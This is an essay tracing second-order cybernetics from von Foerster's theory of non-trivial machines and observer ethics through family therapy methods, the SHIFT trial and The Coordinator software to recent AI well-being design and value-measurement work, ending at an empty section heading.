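By the time von Foerster published his formula about observed and observing systems in 1974, he had some mathematics to explain why observing systems are hard to describe from outside. It is based on a distinction between two kinds of machine, a word he uses for any well-defined way of turning inputs into outputs, whether or not it has moving parts.

A trivial machine is a fixed table that always gives the same output for a given input. With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are four such machines. One always gives the first output, one always gives the second, one pairs the inputs with the outputs in order, and one pairs them in reverse. In general, with X possible inputs and Y possible outputs, there are Y to the power X trivial machines.

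A non-trivial machine also has an inner state, which its own history changes. It follows two rules. The output rule, y = f(x, z), gives the output y for the present input x and the present state z. The state rule, z′ = g(x, z), gives the next state. A clerk with two moods is a simple example:

| Mood | Request | Answer | Next mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Polite | Helps | Patient |
| Patient | Rude | Helps | Offended |
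| Offended | Polite | Refuses | Patient |
| Offended | Rude | Refuses | Offended |

Suppose a tester finds the clerk patient and makes a polite request, then a rude one. The clerk helps both times, and the tester concludes that the clerk always helps. The clerk refuses the next polite request but helps with the one after that. The clerk has followed a strict rule throughout, but has answered the same polite request yes twice and no once.

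A machine with two inputs and two states has four combinations of input and state. The output rule assigns one of two outputs to each combination, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible output rules. The state rule assigns one of two next states to each combination, so there are also 16 state rules. Any output rule can go with any state rule, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 machines, compared with four trivial ones. At least 64 of the 256 are trivial in practice, because each input produces the same output in both states.

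Von Foerster's own counts are larger because he allows more states. He reasons that in each state a non-trivial machine behaves like one of the trivial machines, so the number of useful states equals the number of trivial machines. For two inputs and two outputs that means four states, with 256 output rules (the same figure as above, by coincidence) and 65,536 state rules. Together they make nearly 17 million machines. For four input letters and four output letters, he counts 256 trivial machines and 2 to the power 2,048 non-trivial ones, a number with 617 digits. (He wrote it as 10 to the power 620, which is thousands of times too high, though at that size it hardly matters.)

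His limit on the number of states is a mistake. A counter at a museum door that rings a bell for every tenth visitor has one input, a visitor, and two outputs, ringing and silence. By his formula it could use only two states, but it needs ten, nine of which respond to a visitor with silence. States that give the same output now can lead to different behaviour later, so the number of possible machines has no limit.

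In a 1993 lecture, von Foerster illustrated the difficulty with a story about Ashby, who had joined the BCL after his homeostat work. Ashby built a small box with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states and asked graduate students to find out how it worked. They sat up all night and by morning were "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10 to the power 126 possibilities. The counting rule used here gives 16 to the power 16, about 18 billion billion, so either the box was more complicated than described or the story was exaggerated.

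A large number of possibilities does not by itself make these machines impossible to analyse, though von Foerster took such numbers as proof that nobody could. An answer with four possible values can at best rule out three quarters of the candidates, so 32 perfectly chosen questions could in principle distinguish 18 billion billion candidates. In practice the students would have needed more questions, but the work would not have taken a lifetime. A tester who knows how many states there are can always keep asking questions until the remaining candidates behave alike.

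The main obstacle is that someone testing a living thing doesn't know how many states it has. Suppose a safe opens only after someone enters the right twenty digits in a row. Anyone who has tried only other digits can't tell it from a box that never opens. People can likewise behave in ways that no test has yet revealed, and a tester also can't return them to their starting state and try again.

Von Foerster applied this idea to schools. People want their cars and toasters to be trivial machines, he argued, and they treat children the same way. In his example, a pupil who says that Napoleon was born in 1769 is marked right, and one who says "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, although both answers give the same year. He said that examinations measure how predictable a school has made its pupils. Pask's keyboard trainer also made its pupils predictable, since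 it aimed to have them always respond to the figure 7 with the same keystroke. The checks that make a method a procedure also tend to look for the same result every time, which may be one reason people who took this theory to heart distrusted those checks.

However, a non-trivial machine can still be easy to work with. Anyone who deals with the clerk can ask politely and, if refused, ask politely again. The second request always succeeds, so the person asking doesn't need to know the clerk's mood in advance. This is plain feedback, and it works because it needs far less information than a full description of the clerk.

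### Halve it and add one

If every organism is closed in on itself, it is hard to see why the world contains stable things that people can agree about. Von Foerster offered a model in 1976, in an essay for the 80th birthday of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development. He asked his readers to take a number, halve it and add one, then repeat this with the result. Starting from 4, they get 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Starting from 1, they get 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both series approach 2, which stays the same because half of 2 is 1, and adding 1 gives 2 again.

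This happens because every step halves the distance from 2. Even from a million, twenty steps bring the result to within 1 of it. After enough steps, nobody can tell where the sequence began. Mathematicians call a value that a step leaves unchanged an eigenvalue or a fixed point.

In von Foerster's model, the number stands for what a child observes and the rule for how she responds. She sees a ball, reaches for it, feels it and turns it round, and each movement changes what she sees and feels next. If this loop settles into a stable way of behaving, she has something she can rely on, and von Foerster called an object a "token" for such behaviour. But the loop may not settle. Repeatedly doubling any number except zero makes its size grow without limit, and another of von Foerster's examples ends up alternating for ever between about 2.45 and 0.46.

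The model is good evidence that stable objects could arise from repeated action without anyone storing a picture of them, but much weaker evidence that the observer invents them. Repeatedly halving a number and adding one gives a series that settles at 2, while halving and adding two gives one that settles at 4. Perhaps the halving represents what the child contributes and the added number what the ball contributes, in which case neither alone determines the result. Von Foerster pointed out in 1993 that many different operations lead to the same stable value. For example, repeatedly taking a third of a number and adding four thirds also leads to 2. Two people can therefore agree completely about the ball even though their internal processes are quite different.

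The sum can also guide action, although von Foerster's essay is about perception and offers no such method. In the earlier wheat example, the price was heading for 80, but the published forecast raised it by half the gap between that forecast and 100. Suppose every season begins in the same way and the forecaster always publishes the previous season's final price. If her first forecast is 80, the price is 90 in the first season, then 85, 87.5, 86.25 and 86.875. The prices approach 86⅔, the only forecast that comes true, and she never has to estimate her own influence.

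This is a full procedure, and its observer is part of the system. It also weakens Wiener's objection that runs of social statistics are too short, since she gets to within a quarter of a point in five seasons. But it works only if the seasons stay alike and the farmers do not react too strongly. If they respond three times as much, her forecasts make the market more volatile, with prices of 110, 65 and 132.5.

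### "Act always so as to increase the number of choices"

Von Foerster drew an ethical rule from his theory and presented it in April 1973 to a conference of environmental designers in Virginia, who might have used it. He first told them that the environment as they perceived it was their own invention. Someone who believes this may conclude that nobody else is real, and he answered with a drawing of a man in a bowler hat who thinks everything exists only in his imagination. The people the man imagines resemble him, and they may think the same about him. If he accepts that a claim counts only if it can hold for all of them together, he has to give up being the centre of the universe. Von Foerster admitted that logic does not force anyone to accept this, and that a person has to choose it and is then responsible for the choice.

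Heinz von Foerster's rule was "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." A designer could seemingly apply it, since it refers to a number. We can test this with the household and its thermostat.

One difficulty is which choices to count. A dial that runs from 16 to 26 degrees in whole degrees has 11 settings. If the manufacturer marks it in tenths, it has 101, but no one in the house is noticeably freer. A window that opens adds only one option, and many people would prefer it to all the extra marks. The number depends on the distinctions that somebody decides to draw, which is von Foerster's own point about observers. So he can't hand the rule to a designer without also handing over the decision about what counts. (AI researchers have since worked out mathematical measures of choice.)

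Von Foerster's rule also leaves unclear whose choices count. If the landlord gives each of three tenants a radiator valve with five settings, the flat has 125 possible arrangements instead of five, but the landlord loses the option of keeping the heating bill down. In one version of the rule, von Foerster wrote of the "total number of choices", which suggests adding everyone's together. But a total can rise when someone with thousands of options gains a hundred more and someone with two loses one, and the rule gives no extra weight to the second person.

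Whether an action adds choices also depends on the period over which they are counted. Children who learn their multiplication tables spend months learning to give one fixed answer to each question, which is what von Foerster meant by making them trivial. He joked about a child who is asked for two times three and replies "green". Learning the tables takes choices away over a school year but adds many over a lifetime, since a child who never learns to say "six" will have fewer occupations to choose from at twenty. Protecting a city's spare capacity, as Bateson advised, likewise restricts drivers today to leave more room later.

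Von Foerster answered objections of this kind in an address to family therapists in Paris, published in 1991. A person who feels separate from the world, he said, tells others "Thou shalt", and so produces moral codes. A person who feels part of it can only say "I shall", and von Foerster reserved the word "ethics" for that. On this view the rule was advice for people to give themselves, not a formula for comparing designs, and he wanted it to show in what they did without their preaching it.

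Taken that way, it is quite good advice. A designer who asks what the tenants can no longer do will notice that the new control box has a lock on it. A therapist whose client sees only one way to deal with her mother can look for a second. But the landlord and the tenants may each follow the rule sincerely and still want different control boxes, and advice that people give only to themselves cannot settle that disagreement.

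### Who may say what is good for people

A more serious objection to the theory is that it cannot lead to an engineering procedure. If every purpose belongs to some observer's description, an outside expert has no authority to say what well-being is. An engineer who accepts this has no goal to design for and no way to check the result.

Glanville came close to making this charge from inside the movement. He argued that an observer who says a system has a goal must be able to see the system and the goal as separate things, as when a ship steers for a port. In second-order cybernetics the observer is inside the system and can no longer see them separately. Glanville concluded that goals and purposes belong to first-order cybernetics. A second-order system may have a goal, but people inside it can never know whether it does. He found this "surprising and unnerving", and wondered whether such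 systems might be impossible to describe.

Glanville's own example of a ship's captain counts against his argument. She is on board, knows which port she is heading for, and can use a chart in the cabin to work out the difference between where the ship is and where she wants it to be. A person on a diet is even more fully inside the system and can still read the bathroom scales. Glanville admitted that he was using a spatial metaphor, but his argument seems to depend on taking it literally. Being inside a system makes it harder to see a goal clearly, and people deceive themselves about what they want, so they have reason to check.

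Von Foerster did not follow any such ban either. In 1972 he told cyberneticians that "the goal is clear" for humanity, namely a stable population, economy and resources. This was a judgment about people's well-being made from outside. He compared cyberneticians to doctors, who must act at the scene of an accident. In the same paper he complained that people could not talk back to the mass media, and said that cybernetics could supply "a universally accessible social input device". His group asked for money for SOLON that year, so at that stage he saw the theory as a reason to build something.

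He gave his best reply to the charge in a short paper of 1979. He argued that social cybernetics must be second-order so that the observer who enters a system may "stipulate his own purpose". Otherwise somebody else will determine it, and people will have the excuse that they were only obeying orders. This version of the theory lets the people a system affects specify well-being, instead of leaving that to an expert. Pask had already drawn a distinction that makes this workable, between systems an observer can only watch and make inferences about, which he called taciturn, and systems with which the observer can hold a conversation. An engineer can ask tenants what they are trying to do, which a biologist can't do with a cell.

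A procedure along these lines is easy to write down. For example, the tenants of forty flats could agree in October that bedrooms should stay at 18 degrees overnight, and record that target. The engineer then adjusts the heating. In March, the tenants compare their thermometer readings with the target and say whether they would still choose it. Another block could repeat the procedure, and the engineer never has to decide what is good for anybody.

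The last step is difficult because the engineer has changed the people who set the standard. If most tenants now say 17, they may have learned that they sleep better in a cool room, or they may have got used to a poor boiler. Keeping the October figure helps the tenants compare the two and discuss why their answers changed, but it does not decide which figure is right. The tenants also set the purpose without the baby in the back bedroom or the next tenants, who will inherit the boiler.

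The larger gap is that the theory of the observer offers little guidance on what to do when the people affected disagree. It describes a single organism, closed in on itself, in great detail. But a block of flats houses a hundred people, and a purpose for the block has to come from their individual purposes. Voting rules, such as the family's practice of taking the middle vote, can help combine them, but these rules did not come from the theory.

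In a February 1993 lecture in honour of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, von Foerster said that the theory of autopoiesis had no rules for combining two self-making systems into a third. He called this the "Vance-Owen Problem", after the two diplomats who were then trying to get the warring sides in Bosnia to accept a common state, and proposed it to the sociologists in his audience as a research topic.

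## 1975 to 2000: therapy and office software, two places where methods did follow

Family therapy was the first profession in which many people took up von Foerster's ideas. After he retired to California, he joined the circle of the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto through Bateson's connections. The institute was a centre for family therapy that grew out of the work on the double bind. Müller writes that von Foerster lectured there regularly, and that ideas his engineering colleagues had not accepted spread among therapists and later among management consultants.

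Therapists had a practical use for a theory of the observer. A family talks differently when a therapist is in the room, so the therapist is part of what she observes. Wiener had taken this as a reason to expect little from social science, but therapists have to treat families anyway. They also have an advantage that the BCL never had, because families can tell them when an idea doesn't help.

### Asking the sister

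The Milan group consisted of Mara Selvini Palazzoli, Luigi Boscolo, Gianfranco Cecchin and Giuliana Prata, all trained in psychiatry or psychoanalysis. In 1980 they published rules for interviewing a family. The best known became circular questioning, in which the therapist asks one family member about the relationship between two others and uses the answer to choose the next question.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy has stopped going to school. The therapist asks his younger sister who goes up to his room first in the morning, and she says their mother does. When the therapist asks what their father does then, she says he leaves for work early. The therapist then asks the boy whether his parents talk to each other more on days when he stays at home. A family of four contains six pairs, and the two relatives outside each pair can both describe it, so the therapist can collect twelve descriptions.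 The parents hear these too, often for the first time, so the questions may change the family before anyone offers advice.

Another therapist can learn this in an afternoon, though doing it well takes longer. But the Milan group kept the rest of its work hidden. Barker's Leeds doctoral thesis, *An Exploratory Study of a Reflecting Team's Influence on the Family Meaning* (2016), describes how colleagues watched from behind a one-way mirror while one therapist interviewed the family. The therapist then left the room to consult them and returned with a message meant to push the family into a new arrangement. The message blamed nobody, but the family never heard the discussion that produced it. In *Reflecting teamwork as definitional ceremony*, the Australian therapist Michael White recalls being one of several who came to see the team's anonymity as an ethical and political problem.

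### Letting the family listen

In 1985 the Norwegian psychiatrist Tom Andersen and his colleagues were watching a therapy session in which the family kept drawing the therapist into its pessimism. They offered to let the family hear what they thought. Barker writes that the team walked into the therapy room, while the encyclopedia entry *Reflecting Team (1985)* says that the therapists reversed the lights and microphones so that the family could watch the team through the one-way mirror. In both accounts, the family observed the team that had been observing it. According to Barker, the family talked more hopefully afterwards.

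Andersen's article *The reflecting team* (1987) describes the method. A team behind a screen listens while an interviewer talks with the family. With the family's permission, the interviewer then asks the team what they noticed. The team members discuss it with each other while the family and the interviewer listen. The interviewer then asks the family to comment on what they heard. This exchange can happen once or several times in a session.

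In the case of the boy who stays at home, one team member might say she wondered whether he was keeping his mother company. Another might say he was struck by how quiet the father became when anyone mentioned the grandfather. When the interviewer turns back to the family, the mother says the idea about company is wrong, and the father says he hadn't known he went quiet. The interviewer drops the idea about company and follows the one about the father's silence.

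Some of Andersen's rules come directly from the theory of the observer. Maturana claimed that outside events cannot instruct a living system, and Andersen concluded that a team should not tell a family what to do. Instead, it should offer ideas that are unusual enough to notice but not so unusual that the family rejects them. Team members therefore speak tentatively, and they add to the family's view instead of correcting it ("in addition to how you are thinking, we have thought"). They talk to each other so that the family can listen without having to answer. Barker, summarizing guidelines that several authors later wrote, also advises teams to include every family member, use the family's own words and avoid offering too many ideas at once.

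This is good evidence against Böhlen and Sujarwo's claim. The method has inputs and steps that another team can follow, it treats the observers as part of the system, and its makers meant it to help people. Andersen would have disliked the word "procedure", since he thought of the method as a way of working with families more than a technique, but trainers teach it on counselling courses and supervisors use it with their own trainees. He asked an interviewer not to say that he had developed it alone, according to *Postscripts*, the obituary pages of a family therapy textbook.

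The therapists also took part in discussions within cybernetics. The American Society of Cybernetics' *Continuing the Conversation* (2009), a reprint of a newsletter from 1985 to 1991, includes a fall 1989 discussion of therapy with comments by Andersen and the American therapists Lynn Hoffman, Bradford Keeney and Peggy Penn. A year and a half earlier, the newsletter had printed a series of pieces on whether cybernetics should be useful at all.

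The weak point was how teams judged success. A family's reply tells the team at once whether an idea is welcome, but the family may simply enjoy being listened to, as the household did when somebody asked about its thermostat. White once said that a good reflecting team discussion was worth 4.7 ordinary sessions, apparently as a joke. Barker searched for empirical studies of reflecting teams in family therapy and found five in peer-reviewed journals. The largest combined 59 families from Göttingen and Vienna. About 80 per cent gave positive feedback and two thirds reported that symptoms had improved, but there was no comparison group treated without the team. Families who wanted direct advice were dissatisfied and did not come back. In a smaller study, some families said that they had felt attacked or belittled by the team.

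### When answering back is dangerous

Feminist therapists raised a more basic objection in the 1980s. If everyone in a family is part of one circle, a husband's violence becomes one step in a sequence. He hits his wife, she withdraws, he feels abandoned, and he hits her again. Michele Bograd argued in 1984 that such accounts of wife battering spread responsibility over both partners and hide the man's. In 1985, Virginia Goldner added that family therapists had left out power between men and women, which shapes families from outside. She thought the idea that both partners contribute equally looked like a very sophisticated way of blaming the victim.

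Bateson had made this easier by distrusting the idea of power, which he regarded as a mistake about circular systems because he thought no part of a circuit could unilaterally control the whole. His own wartime sources show why the conclusion doesn't follow. In Richardson's equations for an arms race, each country responds to the other, but one may respond far more strongly. Suppose a wife gives up nine of every ten plans that her husband objects to, and he gives up one in ten of those she objects to. A diagram of their influence on each other is still a circle, and it would look the same if the numbers were equal. A therapist can account for the difference by asking who gives way, who has money, and who is afraid.

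That corrects the description but doesn't settle who is to blame. A woman's remark may well come before her husband's blow, but he is still responsible for hitting her.

The therapist Paul Dell, who had helped bring Maturana's ideas into the field, conceded much of this in 1989. He accepted that the systemic view explains how events fit together but explains little about violence as people live through it. At the Ackerman Institute in New York, Goldner, Penn, Marcia Sheinberg and Gillian Walker developed a more practical reply. They held the man alone responsible for his violence and for stopping it, while exploring with both partners why the relationship had such a hold on them. This seems the better answer, because the therapists took a position on responsibility for the violence and stayed curious about the rest.

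It also showed that circular questions and reflecting teams both depend on clients being able to speak safely. If a wife contradicts her husband in front of a team, he may punish her for it at home, so her silence or agreement is poor feedback. Interviewing her alone first would help, and so would refusing to treat the couple together while she is in danger.

Therapists who work with dangerous situations seem to have accepted this in practice. Barker studied recordings of a reflecting team working with three families in which a teenager had harmed themselves. The team mostly spoke as Andersen recommended, as partners who noticed the family's strengths, but they spoke as experts about managing risk.

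### What the controlled trials measured

Those recordings came from SHIFT, a large trial of family therapy in the English health service. Cottrell, Wright-Hughes and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Effectiveness of systemic family therapy versus treatment as usual for young people*. The trial recruited 832 people aged 11 to 17 from 40 local mental health services. All had harmed themselves at least twice. A computer assigned 415 to family therapy and 417 to their local service's usual treatment. The families and therapists knew which treatment was being given, but the researchers who collected the results did not.

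The therapy followed a manual that therapists at Leeds had developed and revised for the trial. *Trajectories of parent criticism across treatment for youth self‐harm* reports that it combined the Milan approach with later ones and that therapists used circular questions. The manual also included guidelines for the reflecting team. Wright-Hughes, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Harm Intervention*, report that the therapists worked in teams of three or four and had monthly supervision. Independent raters who watched 52 recorded sessions gave the therapists an average of 4.6 out of 5 for keeping to the manual, so therapists could learn to follow the method.

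Family therapy did not reduce self-harm. Over 18 months, 118 of the young people in the family therapy group (28 per cent) went to hospital after harming themselves again, compared with 103 (25 per cent) in usual care. After allowing for the time to each event and for differences between the participants, the risk was 1.14 times as high with family therapy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.49). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 29 to 19 per cent, and the confidence interval rules out a benefit that large. In the usual care group, 87 people received family therapy as part of that care, but they did no better than the others.

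Family therapy did have some advantages on the questionnaires, including on behaviour and suicidal thoughts, but the researchers advise caution because by 18 months they could follow up only 49 per cent of the family therapy group and 40 per cent of the other group. Family therapy also cost £1,266 more per person. Bojke, Cottrell and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term cost-utility analysis of family therapy vs. treatment as usual*, used hospital records to extend the comparison to five years and again found no difference in effectiveness.

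Young people who said they could discuss their feelings easily were less likely to return to hospital after family therapy than after usual care. Those who found it hard were more likely to return after family therapy than after usual care. The researchers tested many such factors, and two passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this result may be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that a treatment that depends on people's answers works better for those who find it easier to talk.

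Other trials have had mixed results. In *Integrative systemic and family therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Hunger-Schoppe, Schweitzer and colleagues (2022) compared cognitive behavioural therapy with a systemic therapy whose manual they based explicitly on second-order cybernetics and von Foerster's ethics. At the end, 78 per cent of the systemic group no longer had the diagnosis, against 45 per cent of the cognitive behavioural group. The result is promising but not secure, because the groups had only 18 and 20 people.

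Open Dialogue, a Finnish approach to psychiatric crises, also took part of its method from Andersen, according to *After the Open Dialogue*. Staff discuss the case in front of the patient, relatives and friends. The first large randomised trial of Open Dialogue, published in August 2026, compared it with usual care in 494 people in England. *New approach to mental health care reduces hospital admissions*, an announcement from NELFT, one of the health service trusts involved, put the favourable result in its title but also reported no difference in the main outcome, the time before a relapse. Open Dialogue patients did report a better quality of life and rated their care more highly, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Open Dialogue Implementation Programme*. A critic quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that staff moving between the two kinds of service had probably made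 the comparison less clear.

All of these trials test a therapy as a whole, so SHIFT cannot show whether the reflecting team helped, did nothing, or did harm that another part of the treatment made up for. Barker found no randomised trial of the reflecting team by itself, though one would not be hard to design. The same therapists could see every family, and a coin toss could decide whether the team behind the screen spoke to the family or only to the therapist.

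### One request, from asking to done

While therapists were changing places with their clients, Fernando Flores was thinking about office work. He had brought Stafford Beer to Chile for Cybersyn, and after the coup he spent three years in prison. He then moved to California, where he worked with Terry Winograd, who had written a program at MIT that answered questions about toy blocks on a table. Their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, rejected much of Winograd's earlier work.

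Their argument drew heavily on Maturana. Researchers in artificial intelligence assumed that a mind works by manipulating an inner picture of the world. Winograd and Flores replied that the picture belongs to an observer's description of the organism. A frog can catch flies without a list of facts about them because its body and its surroundings have shaped each other over time. From the German philosopher Martin Heidegger they took the idea that people mostly act without thinking about their tools, and notice a hammer when it breaks. From the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle they took the idea that speaking is a way of acting, since saying "I promise" is itself making a promise.

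They concluded that a computer cannot understand language, because using language means taking on commitments, and a machine cannot be held to any. Today's chatbots have weakened the claim about understanding. The point about commitments has held up better, since a person or company still has to answer for what a program tells a customer.

Flores's company, Action Technologies, built a message program called The Coordinator on these ideas. Suppose Maria needs a budget from Paul, an accountant. In an ordinary mail program, she would write a note and hope for a reply. In The Coordinator, she first chooses a message type, in this case a request. She then writes the text in her own words and enters two dates, Tuesday for a reply and Friday for the budget.

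When Paul answers, the program offers him a menu that includes promising, declining and making a counter-offer. The last figures will not reach him until the weekend, so he offers the following Monday, and Maria accepts. The program now lists a promise from Paul to Maria, due on Monday, which either of them can look up. On Monday Paul sends the budget and reports that he has finished. The conversation stays open, because only Maria can close it. She tells him a page is missing, he sends it, and she declares herself satisfied.

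The Coordinator keeps track of five or six possible moves and some dates, which an office computer of the 1980s could do easily. It doesn't read the messages, so Maria and Paul do all the interpreting, whereas the BCL's SOLON would have had to work out what a tenant meant by a cold radiator. Maria also judges the result, so the engineer never has to define a good budget. This simple design let people set their own purposes, as von Foerster had wanted.

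The program meets every part of the definition of a procedure, and its last step includes a check of success. It is less clear how far the program is a result of second-order cybernetics. Maturana's theory explains why Winograd and Flores refused to build a machine that understands. But the menu comes from Searle's classification of speech acts, and they could have designed it without any knowledge of biology.

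### "I'll see what I can do"

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the program in her 1994 article "Do Categories Have Politics?" She wrote that basing software on such categories carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

Part of her argument was that the meaning of a remark often depends on how the other person takes it. If Maria mentions in the corridor that the board meets on Monday, Paul may take this as a request, a warning or small talk, and his answer helps to settle which it was. The Coordinator makes Maria choose a label before she sends the message. The rest of her argument was about power. Having to label every message makes people easier to inspect, and she compared the menu with other schemes that institutions use to sort people and keep records of them.

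Paul's menu shows what she meant. If his manager asks for the budget by Friday, he would probably like to say "I'll see what I can do," which keeps her happy and protects him if the figures come in late. The program steers him towards a promise or a refusal, and refusing is much riskier for him than for her. The menu gives both of them the same moves but leaves out the consequences each would face. The feminists had found the same fault in the therapists' circle.

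Winograd replied in the same journal. He agreed that people can use categories to oppress others, but argued that a large organisation could not realistically do without them. A few people who see each other every day can rely on tact and memory, but thousands who never meet need records that mean the same thing to everyone, as in accounting. He thought the important questions were who designs the categories and whether the people who have to live with them take part.

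That reply is right about large organisations, but Action Technologies wrote the categories in The Coordinator, and a clerk whose employer bought the program had no say in them. Suchman was describing what the design made possible, and there is less evidence about what happened in offices. In 1990 Christine Bullen and John Bennett reported on interviews with 223 people in 25 organisations that used such software. People who had The Coordinator mostly ignored the categories and used the program as ordinary electronic mail. It therefore probably did less to discipline workers than Suchman feared and less to coordinate them than Flores hoped.

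### Somebody who can say no

Families and office workers could refuse what they were offered, but general AI laboratories had nobody in that position. The Stanford and MIT laboratories wrote programs that stacked toy blocks, and nobody came back the following week to say that a program had made things worse. Andersen's team heard such complaints from families within the hour. The BCL had more sympathy with the public than those laboratories did, but it too was designing for people it had not met when it proposed a terminal for every citizen.

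The client's presence also made the technical task smaller. A reflecting team does not need a correct theory of the family, because the family discards the ideas that don't fit. The Coordinator needs no model of the business for the same reason. An AI laboratory that wants a program to work for anyone, without someone there to correct it, has to build that knowledge into the program.

But methods of this kind are hard to spread. The median family in SHIFT had six sessions of about an hour and a quarter. If all four members of a team attended, that came to 30 hours of therapists' time per family. The Coordinator was a program and cost almost nothing to copy, but it worked only if both the sender and the recipient of a message agreed to use its terms.

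## 2016 to 2026: systems that learn from people and change them

The Coordinator worked only if two people agreed to use its terms, but a video site starts learning from a visitor at her first click without any such agreement, and what it learns affects what she sees next. In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and three colleagues published a mathematical account of a similar problem, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a program that classifies them. If a bank's program favours applicants with several credit cards, some applicants will open more cards, and next year's records will describe people whose behaviour the program has changed. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues say in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that more than a billion people now use AI systems directly every month.

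Engineers who build these systems face the second-order problem every day, and unlike the BCL they have money, fast computers and many users. If the procedures that Böhlen and Sujarwo found missing exist anywhere, they should exist here. Some researchers have approached the problem with cybernetics in mind, and others have reached it independently.

### Twenty-six plants

Böhlen and Sujarwo tried to supply what they thought second-order cybernetics had left out. They worked in central Bali, where Mead and Bateson had photographed and filmed village life in the 1930s. Young people in traditional villages there know less than their elders about plants for food and medicine, and Böhlen and Sujarwo wanted to find out whether machine learning could help. They thought critics in rich countries worried mostly about programs that watch people, and they were also concerned about people whose knowledge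 is missing from the data.

In their method, a villager films a plant with a phone and describes it aloud. Their software, Catch & Release, cuts the video into still images and uses the spoken words as labels. An expert who was not there can check and correct the labels. The team pays the collector by phone, adds the images to the collection and retrains the classifier. The full sequence has twelve steps, from choosing a species to updating the collection. When the researchers realised that they had filmed several species of bamboo as if they were one, they asked the local collectors to find the right one and received new videos.

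The collection covers 26 plants in more than 50,000 images, or about 1,900 images per plant. That is less than it sounds, because a minute of phone video, at about thirty frames a second, can supply nearly all the images for one plant. The team filmed only in the wet season. Giving each plant a single name also loses most of what people know about it. Balinese villagers use the sugar palm's young leaves for salad and cigarette paper, its sap for wine and its roots for a medicine. A child who points a phone at the tree learns only its name. The researchers found no way to represent cooking or plants' role in worship. They admit that the system "falls short of our original intentions", and in *Machine Learning in Ethnobotany* they say they want a much larger collection.

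Another team can repeat their data collection by getting the free software and following the twelve steps, and can then test the classifier on new pictures. The procedure also treats the villagers as paid partners. But the project's makers wanted young Balinese to know more about plants, and they report no test of that. They could have asked teenagers in two villages to identify ten plants and explain their uses, before and after one village had the classifier for a term. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing test, since the engineering half of the project was tested with the same modest means. They concede that they still need better ways to return the results to the public and to give communities more say in the project.

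### Five phases and three students

A group at Delft University of Technology has used cybernetics more directly, as the plan for a design method. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) cites von Foerster, Mead and Glanville, and describes a design project as a feedback loop with a goal, a sensor and an action.

Their method has five phases. Designers find out what well-being means for the people who use a particular system, make it measurable, design a change, build and test the change with engineers, and start again with what they have learned. In their example, a streaming service wants to help viewers grow as people. The designers interview viewers, choose an existing questionnaire on personal growth, and devise a score for how varied each viewer's playlists are. The service then occasionally inserts an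 unexpected video. If a small trial goes well, the designers compare a large group of viewers who get the unexpected videos with a group who do not.

This would meet the definition of a procedure, and the users help to define the goal. There is little evidence that it works, though. Three master's students tried it, none of whom had designed for AI or for well-being before. One designed a dating app that looks beyond physical appearance, another an app that suggests recipes to suit the people sharing the meal, and the third a Spotify feature that introduces listeners to unfamiliar kinds of music. The students found the literature on well-being overwhelming, and one said, "You don't really know when you are doing it right."

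To judge the results, the researchers asked 17 experts to read a story of 700 to 900 words about each product and rate it on a seven-point scale. The ratings were moderately high for realism, likely benefit and appeal to companies. But the stories were about imaginary users, and two of the experts remarked that they were rather positive. The researchers had also met the students every week, and each student went through the phases only once. Van der Maden and his co-authors acknowledge these limits and ask whether students simply told to design for well-being would have done worse. That comparison would be easy to run, and it would show whether the five phases add anything.

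The music student's measure shows why the test matters. She defined well-being as more engagement with unfamiliar genres, so a listener who leaves the feature playing in an empty room scores well. A better measure would cost more and take longer to produce results. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists seven challenges for this kind of design, including that well-being changes slowly while programs adjust quickly. If a service adjusts its recommendations every night and surveys its users every three months, it makes about ninety adjustments between surveys, so designers can't tell from a bad survey result which adjustment did the harm. They can keep some users on the old settings for comparison, but meanwhile the program still has to base its adjustments on something it can measure every night, usually clicks.

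### Whose answers the model gives

Rebecca Johnson's University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), also draws on Mead and second-order cybernetics. It starts from the idea that an instrument helps to produce what it measures. Her evidence includes a small experiment with PaLM, an earlier Google language model. She asked it how important religion was in its life, then how unimportant, then asked with both words in each order. The answers changed with the wording.

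Her World Values Benchmark uses the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. An evaluator writes several versions of each question and calculates how likely the model is to give each of the survey's possible answers. She averages over the versions, corrects for the model's bias towards certain answers, and compares the result with what people in each country said.

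Johnson measured the distance between a model's answers and a country's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers match exactly. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one country agree with a statement and 40 per cent in another, and that the model gives "agree" a probability of 50 per cent. The divergence is about 0.19 for the first country and 0.02 for the second, so the model is much closer to the second. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model Johnson tested was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands.

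The benchmark gives developers a procedure for finding out whose opinions a model resembles without deciding whose opinions are right, though it does not improve anybody's life by itself. Its treatment of the observer is first-order, because averaging over several wordings treats the questioner's influence as an error to reduce. That seems sensible, and it is further evidence that a second-order difficulty can have an ordinary remedy. Johnson's larger framework, Machine–Society–Human Loops, is about how models, people and institutions shape one another's values. It can help an evaluator decide what to examine, but the evaluator still needs the benchmark to measure it, so the framework is closer to a vocabulary than a method.

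Other papers use only the vocabulary of second-order cybernetics. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) gives as an example a neural network that adjusts itself in response to its errors. But Ashby's homeostat also adjusted itself, and in both cases somebody outside the machine chose the goal. If that definition were right, nearly all machine learning would be second-order cybernetics, and the 2020 claim would be false for a trivial reason. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, apply the same term to two feedback loops in their proposed design for teams of people and AI agents. They present the design as a conceptual architecture, and using the term is not evidence that such a team would work any better.

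### Ten plus half the prediction

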